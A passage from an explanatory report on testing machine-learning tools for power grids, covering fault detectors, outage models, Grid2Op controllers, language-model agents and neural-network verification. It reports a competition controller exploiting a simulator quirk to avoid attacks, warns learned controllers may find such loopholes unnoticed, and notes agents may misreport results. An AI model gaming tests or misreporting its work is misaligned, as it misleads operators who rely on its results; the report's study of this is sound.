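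A high score may also have causes other than leakage. *A Systematic Evaluation of Machine Learning Methods for Fault Detection* (Oelhaf, Kordowich and colleagues, 2026; first presented in 2025) compared 14 models on a small simulated network with two pairs of parallel lines. The best model reached an F1 of 0.991 with 10 ms windows. The researchers used ten-fold cross-validation, in which each tenth of the data serves once as the test set, but did not state whether they kept windows from the same event in the same fold. Leakage is probably not the main explanation, because with 10 ms windows each of the 500 simulated events supplies just one fault window, so the training set cannot contain a near-copy of it.

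The task was easy for other reasons. All the faults were three-phase short circuits, the most severe kind, which make up about 5 per cent of real faults. None had a resistance above 10 ohms. The researchers also cut each recording to 80 ms on either side of the fault and moved the window in steps of 5 ms, so the fault began exactly in the middle of every 10 ms fault window. A relay in service has to recognise a fault that begins anywhere in the window.

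The same group's later benchmark has a similar double-line network, more types of fault and a rule that keeps all windows from one event together. The chosen models missed 19 to 26 per cent of fault windows on two of its four networks. The earlier score alone gave no reason to expect so many misses, although the two results aren't directly comparable because the definition of a fault window also changed. A model that misses one window may also still catch the fault in the next.

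### Labels from repair records

Recordings from a real network avoid the artificial mix of faults, but somebody has to label each fault with its correct location, time and cause. These labels usually come from repair records. A crew may enter the nearest pole rather than the actual spot, fill in the time at the end of the shift, or put "unknown" as the cause. A branch that touches a line and blows away leaves nothing to find, so the fault has no recorded location.

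Wrong labels limit what a test can show. If 3 per cent of the recorded sections are wrong, a perfect model will appear to make 3 per cent of mistakes, and the company cannot use those records to demonstrate an error rate of 1 per cent. It can improve them by having an engineer re-examine every case where model and record disagree, as well as a random sample of those where they agree. (Checking only the disagreements flatters the model, because a model trained on the company's records may have learned to repeat their errors.)

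Missing records are harder to deal with. A fallen conductor that draws too little current to trip a breaker is recorded only if someone notices it and calls the company. The records therefore contain too few of the faults that a tool is most likely to miss.

### Networks the model has never met

A vendor usually trains a model on some networks and sells it for use on others. Oelhaf and colleagues tested this situation in their benchmark by training on randomly generated networks at 20, 110 and 345 kV and testing on four standard networks absent from the training data. They kept all simulations of each generated network in the same subset when dividing the data.

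Detection mostly remained accurate on networks the models had not been trained on, with balanced accuracy of about 87 to 98 per cent. The main exceptions were models trained at 345 kV with measurements from only one end of the line. They scored about 50 per cent on every lower-voltage network, no better than always giving the same answer.

The models could no longer locate faults usefully. With measurements from one end of the line, they were wrong by 27 to 34 per cent of its length on average, or about 3 km on a 10 km line. Always guessing the average fault position in the training data would have given an error of 30 to 31 per cent. The test was also easier than real use, because the researchers supplied measurements from the line they knew to be faulty, whereas a control room first has to find out which line that is.

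Further training on the target network, with measurements from both ends of the line, cut the error to between 8 and 14 per cent on the three higher-voltage networks. The error stayed at about 26 per cent on the medium-voltage network, which is most like a distribution feeder. Models trained only on the target network did about as well, so training on other networks first added little. A model's fault-location score on one company's network is therefore almost no evidence of how well it will do on another's, at least for models like these, which receive waveforms but no data about the lines.

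The benchmark also tests tools on a familiar network under different operating conditions, with mixed results. On the double-line network, the average location error fell from 16 to 5 per cent of the line's length because the new test was easier, with one operating state and only five fault positions. For detection from one end of a line, the random forest dropped to 50 per cent on the same network because it classified nearly every window as a fault, while a simple threshold on the current scored 92 per cent. Any test of a learned model should include such a conventional method for comparison.

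All of this evidence comes from simulation. Public collections of real recordings exist, including one from RTE, but tests on them are few and small. PSRC Working Group C43's *Practical Applications of Artificial Intelligence / Machine Learning in Power System Protection* (2023), a report by relay engineers, describes a model trained on 3,495 simulated events and tested on 81 real ones. The simulated events covered seven kinds of disturbance, but the real ones covered only two.

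### How many faults a test needs

Suppose a tool makes no dangerous mistake in n independent test cases. If its true failure probability is p, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. To reject a failure probability of p or more with 95 per cent confidence, the company needs that chance to be no more than 0.05, so

n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

| Failure probability to rule out | Cases needed with no failure | Years at 40 relevant faults a year |
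|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 7.5 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 75 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 749 |

If the tool fails once, the number of test cases needed to show a failure rate of no more than 1 in 1,000 rises to about 4,700. By the same formula, a perfect score on the 81 real events in the relay engineers' report would still leave a failure rate of up to 3.6 per cent possible.

The relevant faults for the feeder tool are those that leave a conductor on the ground, about 50 a year in the earlier figures. At that rate, supporting an error rate of 1 in 100 would take six years of records. The tool needs an error rate of 1 in 2,500 if the safeguards behind it stop only half its mistakes, and supporting that would take 150 years of records.

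The cases have to be independent, but windows from the same fault are not. Karabulut and colleagues' 76,875 windows come from only 75 faults, so even an error-free result on all of them would rule out only failure rates above 3.9 per cent. Two hundred faults in one storm also count as fewer than 200 independent cases if the same faulty indicator or outdated map affects many of them.

Pooling records across companies is probably the most useful thing the industry could do here, although the results on unfamiliar networks suggest that it will help detection more than location. Simulation can supply any number of cases, but the resulting failure rate applies to the simulator. Recorded data alone will hardly ever be enough to demonstrate a failure rate much below 1 in 1,000, so the company has to rely on safeguards that don't depend on the model.

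### When most alarms are false

A detector that finds 99 per cent of faults and raises a false alarm on 1 per cent of healthy windows sounds very good. Suppose that 1 window in 10,000 contains a fault. In a million windows it would produce:

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault | 99 | 1 | 100 |
| No fault | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |

Only 99 of the 10,098 alarms, or about 1 in 100, are correct, so operators will soon stop taking them seriously. For half the alarms to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 1 in 10,000.

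The problem is hard to see in research data sets because they contain so many faults. Nearly half of the windows in Karabulut and colleagues' data contain a fault, so the same detector would be right in 99 alarms out of 100 there. In continuous operation, a detector that receives a new window every 5 ms examines 17 million a day, nearly all of them healthy. Designers therefore often use a simple trigger to pick out disturbances first and run the model only on those.

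The healthy cases that matter are switching operations, starting motors and other events that look a little like faults. Oelhaf and colleagues left harmless switching out of the benchmark's fault-detection task, and they warn that the reported false-alarm rates do not cover such events. A control room would learn more from the number of false alarms per feeder per year, measured on several months of ordinary recordings, than from a false-alarm rate given as a percentage of windows.

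### Designing a sound test

How to split the data between training and testing depends on what the tool is claimed to do. Whatever the claim, all windows from one fault belong on the same side of the split, and so do all faults from one storm if they share a cause. If the company will use the tool on the feeders it was trained on, it should train on earlier years and test on later ones, because the tool will run on data recorded after its training, and switches, cables and wind farms change over time. If a vendor claims that the tool works on other networks, the test should use whole networks that were not in the training data. Developers must set every scaling factor and alarm threshold using the training data alone. Someone other than the developers should hold the final test set, since a team that tries 50 versions on it and keeps the best may choose one that scored well by chance.

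A single score gives all mistakes equal weight. The company should count missed faults, false alarms, wrong fault types and wrong sections separately, and weight each by its consequences. It should also report separate results for fallen conductors.

The costs also determine when the tool should abstain. It should answer only when q × C_w is less than C_a, where q is the chance that its answer is wrong, C_w is the cost of a wrong answer and C_a is the cost of giving none. If abstaining means sending a crew to patrol the line, and energising the wrong section is 500 times as bad, the tool should abstain whenever q exceeds 1 in 500.

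Phung and colleagues report that their models could reach 99 per cent accuracy by abstaining on 4 to 16 per cent of cases. Whether a model abstains depends on either the probability it assigns to its answer or the ratio of the difference between two fault types to the meters' error. Most of the abstentions were on high-resistance faults. This is good for safety, but the tool therefore offers least help with the faults that are hardest to find by other means. The 99 per cent is also still an average over all the cases it answered.

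Abstention works only if the tool's confidence is calibrated, meaning that about 98 per cent of the answers it gives with 98 per cent confidence are right. Neural networks are often overconfident, especially on unfamiliar inputs. Calibration is simple to check at moderate confidence, but checking it at the extremes takes many cases. For answers with a stated error risk of 1 in 500, testers need about 1,500 without a mistake to confirm that the risk is that low.

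Conformal prediction can give a guarantee from fewer cases. The engineer takes, say, 199 past faults not used in training and scores each as 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the true section. The 190th smallest score becomes the limit. For a new fault, the tool lists every section whose score is within the limit, so it may answer "B or C". If new faults come from the same mix as the 199, the list will contain the true section at least 95 per cent of the time. This guarantee is an average over all faults, so if 1 fault in 20 leaves a conductor on the ground, the tool could be wrong about every one of those and still meet it. To get a guarantee for fallen conductors, the engineer has to calibrate on them separately, which again requires enough recordings.

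### Storm damage and restoration times

Outage tools have similar problems. A storm-damage model predicts how many faults each district will have from the weather forecast, tree cover and the age of the equipment, so that the company can call in crews a day or two early. Each major storm counts as one case for this purpose, so a company with tens of thousands of outage records may have only 40 cases. A random split puts neighbouring districts from the same storm, with nearly the same wind, into both training and test data. The test should keep whole storms out of the training data and use the forecast issued at the time instead of the wind measured afterwards.

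The test should also leave the worst storm on record out of the training data, then check how well the model predicts its damage. An ordinary random forest averages past outcomes, so it can never predict more damage than the worst it was trained on. This is a serious defect in a tool meant mainly to prepare for exceptional storms.

Estimates of restoration time usually draw on the type of fault, the number of customers affected, the weather and the crews available. The finished record of an outage also contains the cause, the crew's arrival time and the parts replaced, which nobody knew when the first customer asked for an estimate. A model tested on finished records will therefore seem much better than it is, so developers have to reconstruct what the control room knew at the time of each estimate. If they train a model during a storm, they must also account for outages that have not yet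 ended, or it will learn mainly from the short ones.

The average error is a poor measure here, because power that returns an hour late is worse for most customers than power that returns an hour early. The company could instead publish a time by which the model predicts 80 per cent of such outages will be over, and check how many were. It should check storms separately from ordinary days, since a model can reach 80 per cent overall while predicting times that are far too early in every storm.

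### California's tool for planned outages

The California Independent System Operator (CAISO) handles hundreds of outage requests a day, many of them from owners who want to take a line or a power station out of service for maintenance. Staff check each one, because a wrong date or piece of equipment would carry over into the studies of whether the network can withstand a further loss. Since 2025 CAISO has been trying out Genie, a tool based on language models from the software company OATI. *Exploring AI to support smarter grid management*, CAISO's own account by Abdul-Rahman and Gopinathan, describes a tool that is meant to flag anomalies in new requests, identify the parts of the network they affect and recommend next steps. Genie bases its answers on past requests and operating procedures that it looks up, which reduces false statements. Operators still make the final decision.

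Neither CAISO nor OATI appears to have published an accuracy figure for Genie. Abdul-Rahman and Gopinathan mention performance targets without stating them. In July 2025 Latitude Media's *Under the hood of CAISO's AI outage management pilot* reported that operators were testing four components one at a time, after OATI had checked the models on invented test cases. The first measure of success was to be review time, and CAISO was still working out how long a review took without the tool. CAISO's *2025 Year in Review* lists the pilot among the year's control-centre upgrades. DISTRIBUTECH's *Here, at last*, a description of a 2026 conference session, says the session will cover how the partners selected and evaluated the models, but it contains no results.

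Testing the components separately is sensible because it shows where a mistake arises. Review time is a weak measure on its own, since reviews also get shorter when people check less. Invented cases contain only the errors that their writers thought of. CAISO's archive is a better source, since it must include many requests that staff sent back or corrected. CAISO could run Genie on the original versions and count how many of the known errors it flags and how many valid requests it questions. The test would have to hide every document dated after the request, or the tool might look up the corrected version.

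As an invented example, suppose such a test found that 4 of 200 daily requests contain an error, and that the tool flags 90 per cent of those and 5 per cent of the rest. Staff would then get 13 or 14 flags a day, of which 3 or 4 would be right. That ratio would be unacceptable in a relay but is acceptable here, because a false flag takes only a few minutes to deal with. The tool would also miss an error every two or three days, which staff would catch only if they still read unflagged requests.

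## Testing network controllers in simulation

Recordings are of little use for testing a network controller, because it switches lines or changes generation, and each action changes the conditions for the next one. Engineers can test a fault locator on recordings because its answer does not change where the fault was.

How often a learned controller agrees with past operators is weak evidence of its quality, because the records show only what happened after the operators' own actions. Suppose that at 8 a.m. on a recorded day an operator relieved an overloaded line by splitting a substation, so that its circuits connected to two separate busbars (the conductors that join them) instead of one. Given the same readings, the controller would have cut a power station's output. That choice might have led to a cheaper afternoon or a blackout, but the records cover only the afternoon with the substation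 split.

Even a small error rate can make a controller likely to fail within a week, which contains 2,016 five-minute steps. If a controller made a fatal mistake in 1 step out of 1,000, it would complete only 13 per cent of weeks (0.999²⁰¹⁶). To complete 90 per cent, it could make no more than about one in 19,000 steps. This calculation treats the steps as independent, which they are not, because a poor action at noon may do no harm until the evening peak, and it may leave the network in a layout that never occurred in training, where the controller's next choices are worse.

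*Reinforcement Learning for Electricity Network Operation* (2020) notes that the trial and error of reinforcement learning cannot be allowed on a live network. Researchers therefore train and test controllers in a simulator.

### How Grid2Op works

Much of the published research on switching controllers uses Grid2Op, open-source software from RTE. At each five-minute step, the controller receives an observation that includes the output of every generator, the demand, the layout of every substation and the loading of every line (its current divided by its thermal limit). The controller can switch a line, move equipment between the two busbars of a substation, change the output of generators, curtail wind or solar power, use batteries, or do nothing. It can also test an action on a short forecast before taking it. Grid2Op then moves to the next values of demand and generation and solves the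 AC power flow.

*RL2Grid* (Marchesini, Donnot and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark built on Grid2Op, describes the main restrictions on a controller. Generators can change their output only so fast, and the controller must wait several steps before switching the same line or substation again. The controller still has many actions to choose from, since one substation on the larger grids can have more than 65,000 layouts.

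An overloaded line does not trip at once. In a 2026 competition run by the AI4RealNet project, the simulator disconnects a line after more than three consecutive overloaded steps, or immediately if its current exceeds twice the limit. The flow then shifts to other lines, so one neglected overload can start a cascade. Krame Kadurha, van der Burg and colleagues (2026), in *A Rollout-Based Approach to Real-Time Topology and Dispatch Control*, describe what ends a run early: the power flow has no solution, or the generators cannot deliver the changes asked of them within their limits. Their score for each run is

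S = 0.8 C_op + 0.2 C_lc

where C_op falls with the cost of energy losses, of changes to generation and of any blackout, and C_lc rises with the share of available renewable energy that the network uses. On the C_op scale, immediate failure gives −100 and doing nothing gives 0.

A score like this combines safety with economy. Krame Kadurha and colleagues' controller completed more week-long scenarios in the final (189 of 208) than in the validation round (184 of 208), yet its score fell from 72.93 to 64.39, and they have not found out why. Judging safety therefore requires the number of blackouts as well as the score.

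### The competitions

RTE started the "Learning to Run a Power Network" (L2RPN) competitions in 2019. The first used a grid of 14 substations and 20 lines, and the organisers ranked the finalists on 10 secret scenarios. The winner first trained a neural network to imitate good examples, then used Q-learning, in which the network estimates the long-run reward of each possible action.

The 2020 competition attracted over 300 participants (Marot, Donnot and colleagues, *Learning to run a Power Network Challenge*, 2021). It added an "opponent", a program that disconnects heavily loaded lines at random. *Think Twice, Act Once* (2025), which describes a method combining a language model with reinforcement learning, reports that the competition's test set had 24 week-long runs. By the zero-failure formula, a perfect record on 24 weeks would still be consistent with a blackout in 12 per cent of weeks.

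The top entries in 2020 rarely relied on machine learning alone. *Imitation Learning for Intra-Day Power Grid Operation through Topology Actions* (2024) reports that four of the top five combined it with simulation of candidate actions, and that one top entry used only rules.

*Reinforcement Learning Based Power Grid Day-Ahead Planning and AI-Assisted Control* (Fuxjäger, Kozak and colleagues, 2023) describes the 2022 winner, an agent from the Austrian company enliteAI. While all lines are within limits, the agent only returns substations and generators gradually to their normal state. When a line overloads, a neural network trained by tree search proposes switching actions, while a conventional optimiser calculates a change in generation. Tree search simulates sequences of actions and explores the promising ones further, as chess programs do. The agent simulates both remedies and chooses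 the one that lowers the highest line loading more. If neither is sufficient, it combines them.

Adding the learned part to the optimiser raised this agent's survival rate on the 118-substation grid only from 75 to 82 per cent, but cut the cost of changing generation by 60 per cent. When Fuxjäger and colleagues later let the agent use switching alone on days with congestion, it left 5.2 per cent of the overloads in place, compared with 0.4 per cent for an even mix of switching and redispatch.

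### Scores in 2025 and 2026

Marchesini and colleagues tested standard learning methods without the refinements of the competition winners. One of them is PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a widely used form of reinforcement learning that adjusts the controller in small steps. They also tried adding one of two simple rules taken from operators' practice. The figures are the average share of a simulated month that the grid stayed up:

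| Grid | PPO alone | PPO, idle while lines are below 95% | PPO, restores the normal layout when safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 substations | 0.74 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| 36 substations, random outages | 0.06 | 0.17 | 0.29 |
| 118 substations, planned maintenance only | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.18 |
| 118 substations, random outages and batteries | 0.04 | 0.18 | 0.28 |

A rule that any engineer could write improved survival more than most changes of learning method did, and success on the small grid did not carry over to larger ones. The methods could probably do better with more training, because the researchers stopped after 48 hours. On the smallest grid, they also tried penalising the controller explicitly for overloads, but it performed worse and overloaded lines even more.

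The small grid is now close to solved. In *Learning to Run Power Networks*, Zetto, Schäfer and Huang (2026) report an agent with tree search that survived an average of 98.43 per cent of a four-week run, compared with 10.5 per cent for doing nothing. Two details weaken this figure as safety evidence. It averages the best point each training run reached, which favours lucky moments. It also measures time survived, so a run that ends in a blackout on the last day scores about 96 per cent, although a network company would consider it a failure.

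Krame Kadurha and colleagues' controller, among the five top-ranked entries in the 2026 competition, contains no learned decision rule. It proposes switching actions from a prepared library and from linear estimates of how flows would shift, calculates changes in generation with an optimiser, and simulates each candidate ten minutes ahead. Ninety-nine per cent of its decisions took less than 0.77 seconds each. The team had tried learned components in three places. A network that proposed extra actions gave no detectable benefit, one that ranked actions only matched the hand-written ranking, and one that chose actions directly did worse after training than before. The team tested only its own models, so these results don't show whether learning helps in general. Still, a vendor who credits a good benchmark score to AI should show the score with the learned part switched off.

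The same controller also exploits a quirk in the test. The opponent attacks lines from a list of 22 in three regions, but cancels an attack if any listed line in that region is already out of service. The controller therefore keeps one listed line out of service in each region. Over 764 practice weeks, this cut attacks from 2,378 to 62 and raised completed weeks from 679 to 706. A policy that only reconnects lines, a step every control room takes after a fault, completed fewer weeks than doing nothing (92 against 152) and faced nearly three times as many attacks.

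The trick would be harmful on a real network, because lightning can still strike a region where a line is already out, and the network would have one line fewer to withstand it. Krame Kadurha and colleagues found the loophole themselves and openly measured its effect, but a learned controller could find one by trial and error without its developers noticing. Testers therefore need to examine how a controller keeps the simulated network running, as well as how often it succeeds.

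### What the simulator leaves out

Grid2Op calculates the grid's steady state every five minutes of simulated time. It omits everything that happens between those calculations and much of what goes wrong in a real control room.

| Missing from the simulation | What a good score can hide |
|---|---|
| Fast dynamics, such as oscillations and generators falling out of step | A switching action that gives acceptable flows on paper but destabilises the network within seconds |
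| Voltage limits | A network in which every line is within its limit while voltage moves out of range |
| Realistic protection | Relays that trip on voltage, frequency or apparent distance to a fault and turn one outage into several |
| Bad measurements | An action that suits the reported network but not the actual one, because a breaker's position is wrong |
| Human delay | Advice that was right when the tool gave it and wrong when the operator acted on it |

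The simulation tests voltage only in part. The AC power flow calculates voltages, and a run ends if the equations have no solution, which is a crude sign of voltage collapse. But a voltage that is too high or too low neither ends the run nor counts towards the score that Krame Kadurha and colleagues describe.

Testers can add the effects in the last two rows themselves. They can change a breaker position in the observation while leaving the simulated network unchanged, or apply each action two steps late. They can then count how many runs still survive. A controller whose actions must be carried out within one step is of little use as an advisory tool. The first three rows require different software, which solves the equations of generators, their controls and their relays in steps of milliseconds or less.

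Marchesini and colleagues identify other gaps. The demand and weather data are synthetic, and the largest grid has 118 substations, while real grids have hundreds or thousands. The simulated outages are random, whereas the N-1 rule covers every credible outage.

The best agents simulate their actions before taking them, and in a competition they use the same equations as the test itself. This gives them an advantage they would not have in a control room, where the tool's model of the network differs from the real network. A fairer test would give the controller a slightly wrong model, for instance with line impedances off by a few per cent or one substation out of date.

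### The Iberian blackout

Continental Spain and Portugal lost power on 28 April 2025. In March 2026, ENTSO-E (2026), the association of European transmission operators, published the final report of a 49-member expert panel. The panel found many interacting causes, including oscillations, gaps in voltage and reactive power control, rapid reductions in output and generator disconnections in Spain. According to pv Europe's *Expert report identifies causes of Iberian blackout*, voltage fluctuations and oscillations first led to widespread shutdowns of generators, many of them solar and wind plants, and excessive voltage then led to a cascade of further shutdowns. ENTSO-E describes the blackout as the first in Continental Europe's network to involve cascading generator disconnections along with rising voltage.

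An overvoltage cascade sustains itself because many power stations hold voltage down by absorbing reactive power. If high voltage makes a station's protection disconnect it, that absorption stops, voltage rises further and the next station trips. Lightly loaded lines also raise voltage because they produce more reactive power than they consume.

A test of thermal limits would miss this kind of failure. It might even record an improvement, since lower flows reduce line loadings even as voltage climbs. Zetto and colleagues found that their agent learned fastest when it received only the line loadings, and that it survived about as long as one that received every available measurement, including voltages. This result makes sense on a benchmark where voltage can hardly ever end a run, but it would be reckless to design a real controller on that basis.

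The blackout involved physics that a simulator leaves out. ENTSO-E does not list a learned controller among the causes, and a conventional optimiser tested only on line loadings would miss the same physics. To cover such an event, a test needs a dynamic model that includes the generators' voltage controls and disconnection settings. Even with that model, nobody can replay the day exactly. Digital Substation reports that too few fast synchronised instruments were in place to fully reconstruct the oscillations in the minutes before the blackout.

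### Several controllers at once

Most of these benchmarks put one controller in charge of the whole grid. Real networks have many controllers, run by different companies, and controllers that are safe individually can be unsafe in combination. For example, if a line has 20 MW to spare, controllers in two neighbouring regions might each move 15 MW onto it in the same minute. Each controller's check of its own action would show 5 MW still to spare, but the two actions together would overload the line by 10 MW.

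Tapia, Colbert-Kelley and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Enhanced Decision-Making Capabilities in a Noncooperative Social Welfare Optimization Game*, a working paper from the research organisation RAND, studied interaction of a different kind with a game-theory model. Generators choose how much to produce, and load aggregators, which act for groups of consumers, choose how much to consume. The researchers judge the whole system by

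W = Σ Uᵢ − Σ Cⱼ − λ |M|

where Uᵢ is the benefit to aggregator i, Cⱼ is the cost to generator j, M is the mismatch between production and consumption including losses, and λ is a large penalty. In each round the program picks one player at random to choose a new level. Better options are more likely, but a bad one is always possible. Some players lose their connection for a while and cannot change anything.

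In the main experiment, players without AI could choose only levels close to their current one, while players with AI could choose from the full range. The researchers ran 50 simulations of 1,000 rounds for each number of AI players. With one AI player of each kind, W rose slowly to its highest level. With a few, it rose faster and stayed fairly stable, though the paper is inconsistent about whether "a few" was three or six. As more AI players were added, more runs reached the highest level and then dropped towards a much worse state.

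The drops began with rare bad choices. A player with the full range can make a very large mistake, and the next player, with limits of its own, often cannot compensate. Players confined to small changes acted as a buffer. When the researchers confined the AI players to small changes too, the drops disappeared. Separately giving AI players faster decisions, more reliable communication or a better chance of picking the best option did not cause the same decline.

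The finding therefore concerns how large a step many independent players may take, and it would apply equally to conventional software with the same freedom. The model does not represent overloaded lines or cascading failures. Tapia and colleagues could not fully reproduce the published results of the model they started from, and the working paper has had no formal peer review. RAND's article for general readers overstates the work by describing it as simulations of "a working power grid".

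The paper is still a useful warning about test design. The system did well with one AI player, so each company that tested its own controller in an otherwise unchanged system would have approved it. The decline appears only in a test that varies the number of such controllers. *MARL2Grid-TR* (Marchesini, Boguslawski and colleagues, 2026) offers the first benchmark for several learning controllers on one grid. A network company could go further and test its candidate alongside the tools its neighbours use, if their vendors agree.

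### Language-model agents

Some newer tools are built around a language model that receives a request in words, calls a power-flow program or another tool, and uses the result to choose the next step. GridMind and Grid-Agent are prototype agents that run grid studies or propose actions. If a conventional program does the calculation, the numbers can be exact, but the agent may still study the wrong line, use an outdated network model or misreport a correct result.

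The chance of an error grows with the number of steps. An agent that gets each step right 99 per cent of the time completes a ten-step study without error in 90 per cent of cases. At 95 per cent per step, the figure falls to 60 per cent.

In *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems*, Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues (2026) reviewed AI agents in power systems, vehicles and robots, high-performance computing, and communication networks. In all four fields, they found no safety guarantees when conditions change or an attacker interferes, no standard tests of trustworthiness, little use of formal verification or run-time monitoring, and inadequate human oversight. They want developers to report how well an agent uses its tools, keeps track of earlier results, plans, follows policy and sticks to its goal, not just the share of tasks it completes.

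That advice matters when reading a success rate from PowerAgentBench or any other benchmark for such agents. An agent that completes all 50 tasks in a test may still fail on up to 6 per cent of similar ones. The rate also does not distinguish harmless failures, such as an error message, from dangerous ones, such as a confident report that the network was secure when the agent had left out half the contingencies. A tester should give the agent the same request many times in different words, remove a piece of data it needs, and count how often it detects the gap. An agent that proposes actions also needs long simulated runs, like any other controller, because a correct answer to one study question is little evidence that it will make good decisions throughout a day.

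### Choosing the scenarios

Testers learn little from ordinary days, since most controllers survive them. Fuxjäger and colleagues discarded the 118 days out of 364 on which no congestion occurred. Competition organisers create stress with the opponent, which disconnects lines. In the 2026 version, each region's opponent waits 30 hours on average between attacks, keeps a line out for about two hours, and is four times as likely to choose the most heavily loaded line on its list as the least loaded one.

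Random attacks can easily miss a critical outage. Engineers can instead test all single outages by running a contingency analysis on each state that the controller creates. Combinations of outages are too numerous to test this way, so engineers have to choose them by common cause, such as two circuits on the same towers, a storm that crosses a valley, or a relay setting shared by many solar plants.

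Simulations can also test how a controller copes with forecast errors. Fuxjäger and colleagues had their agent plan a day's switching from one forecast, then changed the wind. In two cases, all wind farms produced 10 per cent more or less than expected. In the other two, output rose by 25 per cent in one half of the grid and fell by 25 per cent in the other. More than 75 per cent of the switching actions still reduced congestion compared with doing nothing. A small share made it much worse, causing overloads that the researchers call potentially disastrous. A safety case has to address these few actions, which don't show up in the average.

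A failure rate from hand-picked scenarios is not the rate to expect in service. To convert one into the other, the tester weights each kind of scenario by how often it really occurs:

P(failure) = Σₛ P(s) × P(failure | s)

Suppose a controller fails in 1 ordinary week out of 1,000 and in 1 storm week out of 5, and that two weeks a year are stormy. A test in which half the weeks were stormy would show a failure rate of about 10 per cent. In service, the controller would fail in about 0.9 per cent of weeks, or roughly once every two years. Storm weeks account for eight-ninths of those failures, so further testing should concentrate on them. The estimate of how often such weeks occur is often the weakest part of the calculation, because companies have few records of extreme events.

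Some testers use a program that keeps adjusting simulated outages and weather to find conditions in which the controller fails. This is probably the best way to find weaknesses before they cause harm. However, it doesn't give a failure rate, and a search that finds no failures may have missed them.

### Hardware in the loop

In a hardware-in-the-loop test, engineers connect real equipment, such as a relay or controller, to a simulated network. A special computer solves the network's equations in real time, typically in steps of about 50 microseconds. Amplifiers turn the calculated voltages and currents into the signals the device would receive in a substation. When the device sends a trip command, the simulator opens the corresponding simulated breaker and calculates how the network responds.

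Such a test covers conditions that a simulation like Grid2Op omits. The relay runs its actual firmware and settings, messages arrive late or not at all, and the controller has to work with the measurements its instruments provide. A learned controller that decides in under a second on a research computer may take longer on substation hardware, or may act on a measurement that is several seconds old. The test can also show two devices working against each other, such as a controller that restores a line and a relay that keeps tripping it. This evidence is hard to replace for a learned relay, which has to act within milliseconds.

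The main limitation is time, because the simulation cannot run faster than the equipment. The 208 test weeks of the 2026 competition would take four years on one test bench. Engineers therefore need to run thousands of scenarios in fast software first, repeat the worst few hundred in a dynamic simulation, and reserve the hardware for perhaps a few dozen disturbances lasting seconds or minutes each.

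Connecting real hardware to a simulated network does not correct errors in the network model. If the model leaves out the voltage at which solar plants disconnect, a simulation of the morning of the Iberian blackout will show no problem, even with a real relay attached.

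## Proving properties of a trained neural network

Simulation, however long, can test a learned tool on only a finite number of inputs, and the tool's output may change abruptly between two of them. Formal verification proves mathematically that a network's output stays within a stated limit for every input in a stated region. For a network that chooses generator outputs, the region might be every combination of demands between 60 and 100 per cent of their maximum, and the limit might be that no line carries more than its rating.

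A proof covers all of such a region, including the corners, which random sampling almost never reaches. If the grid has 99 loads, the chance that a random sample puts every load in the top or bottom tenth of its range is about 1 in 10⁶⁹. This matters because the worst errors tend to occur near the edges of the region.

### Interval bounds and the exact encoding

Most of this work concerns networks built from ReLU units. If z is the weighted sum of a unit's inputs, its output is relu(z), which is z if z is positive and 0 otherwise.

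The proofs that need the least computation use interval bounds. The engineer uses the range of each input to calculate the highest and lowest z that each unit could have, then passes the resulting output ranges to the next layer. To find the highest z, the engineer takes the highest value of each input with a positive weight and the lowest value of each input with a negative weight.

Take a tiny network with two inputs between 0 and 1:

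y = relu(x₁ − x₂) + relu(x₂ − x₁)

Each difference lies between −1 and 1, so each unit's output lies between 0 and 1, and y is at most 2. That bound is correct but too loose, because the two differences cannot both be positive at once. Interval bounds treat the units as independent, although both depend on the same inputs.

The exact method describes each unit by inequalities. If z lies between L and U, with L negative and U positive, the unit's output a satisfies

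a ≥ z, a ≥ 0, a ≤ U·r, a ≤ z − L(1 − r)

where r is either 0 or 1. When r is 0, the second and third inequalities force a to be 0, and the first then requires z to be 0 or less. When r is 1, the first and last force a to equal z, which cannot be negative. The inequalities therefore reproduce the unit exactly. A mixed-integer solver, which handles optimisation problems where some variables must be whole numbers, can then search for the input that gives the largest output. In the example it has four cases to consider:

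| r₁ | r₂ | Inputs allowed | Largest y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | x₁ = x₂ | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | x₁ ≥ x₂ | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | x₂ ≥ x₁ | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | x₁ = x₂ | 0 |

The true maximum is 1. If the safety limit is 1.5, the exact method proves that the network stays within it. Interval bounds do not prove this, but their failure is not evidence that the network exceeds the limit.

Exact verification takes a lot of computation because every unit adds a binary variable r. A network with 150 units has 2¹⁵⁰ combinations of values. Solvers rule out most of these without trying them, but the time can still grow exponentially with the number of units.

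Many researchers now use a compromise, the program α,β-CROWN, which encloses each unit's output between straight lines. In the example, relu(z) is never above (z + 1)/2. Adding the upper lines for the two units gives y ≤ (x₁ − x₂ + 1)/2 + (x₂ − x₁ + 1)/2 = 1, which also proves the limit of 1.5. In larger networks the bounds are somewhat loose, so the program splits the problem into parts and bounds each one separately. As *Toward AI Trustworthiness* (2026) explains, the program returns "true", "false" or "unknown" within a time limit. "Unknown" is common for large networks, and in a safety case it has to count as a failure to prove the claim.

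### Classifiers for secure operation

Venzke and Chatzivasileiadis (2019) introduced these methods to power systems in *Verification of Neural Network Behaviour*. They trained networks to classify an operating point as safe or unsafe, mostly by the N-1 rule, then calculated how far the inputs could move from a given point before the classification changed.

The network for a grid with 9 buses (connection points, roughly substations) had 150 units and classified 98.3 per cent of test cases correctly. Each such calculation took 5.5 seconds on average on a laptop. The network for a 162-bus grid had 400 units, and the solver had found no answer after 50 minutes. Venzke and Chatzivasileiadis then retrained both networks with 80 per cent of the weights set to zero. This cut the average time on the small grid to 0.3 seconds and made the larger problem solvable.

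A solver can prove how a classifier will answer, but the answer may still be wrong. On the 162-bus grid, the solver searched for the nearest point to zero generation that the network classified as safe. It found one at a distance of 65.2 per cent of the input range, but the nearest point that was actually safe lay at 66.2 per cent. The solver had therefore proved that the network was right up to 65.2 per cent and had found an unsafe point that the network classified as safe. Engineers could make this comparison only because they also had a conventional calculation of which points were safe.

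Such counterexamples are useful for training. On the 9-bus grid, adding 1,152 of them to the training data raised accuracy on unseen cases from 97.8 to 99.5 per cent.

### Worst cases in learned power flow

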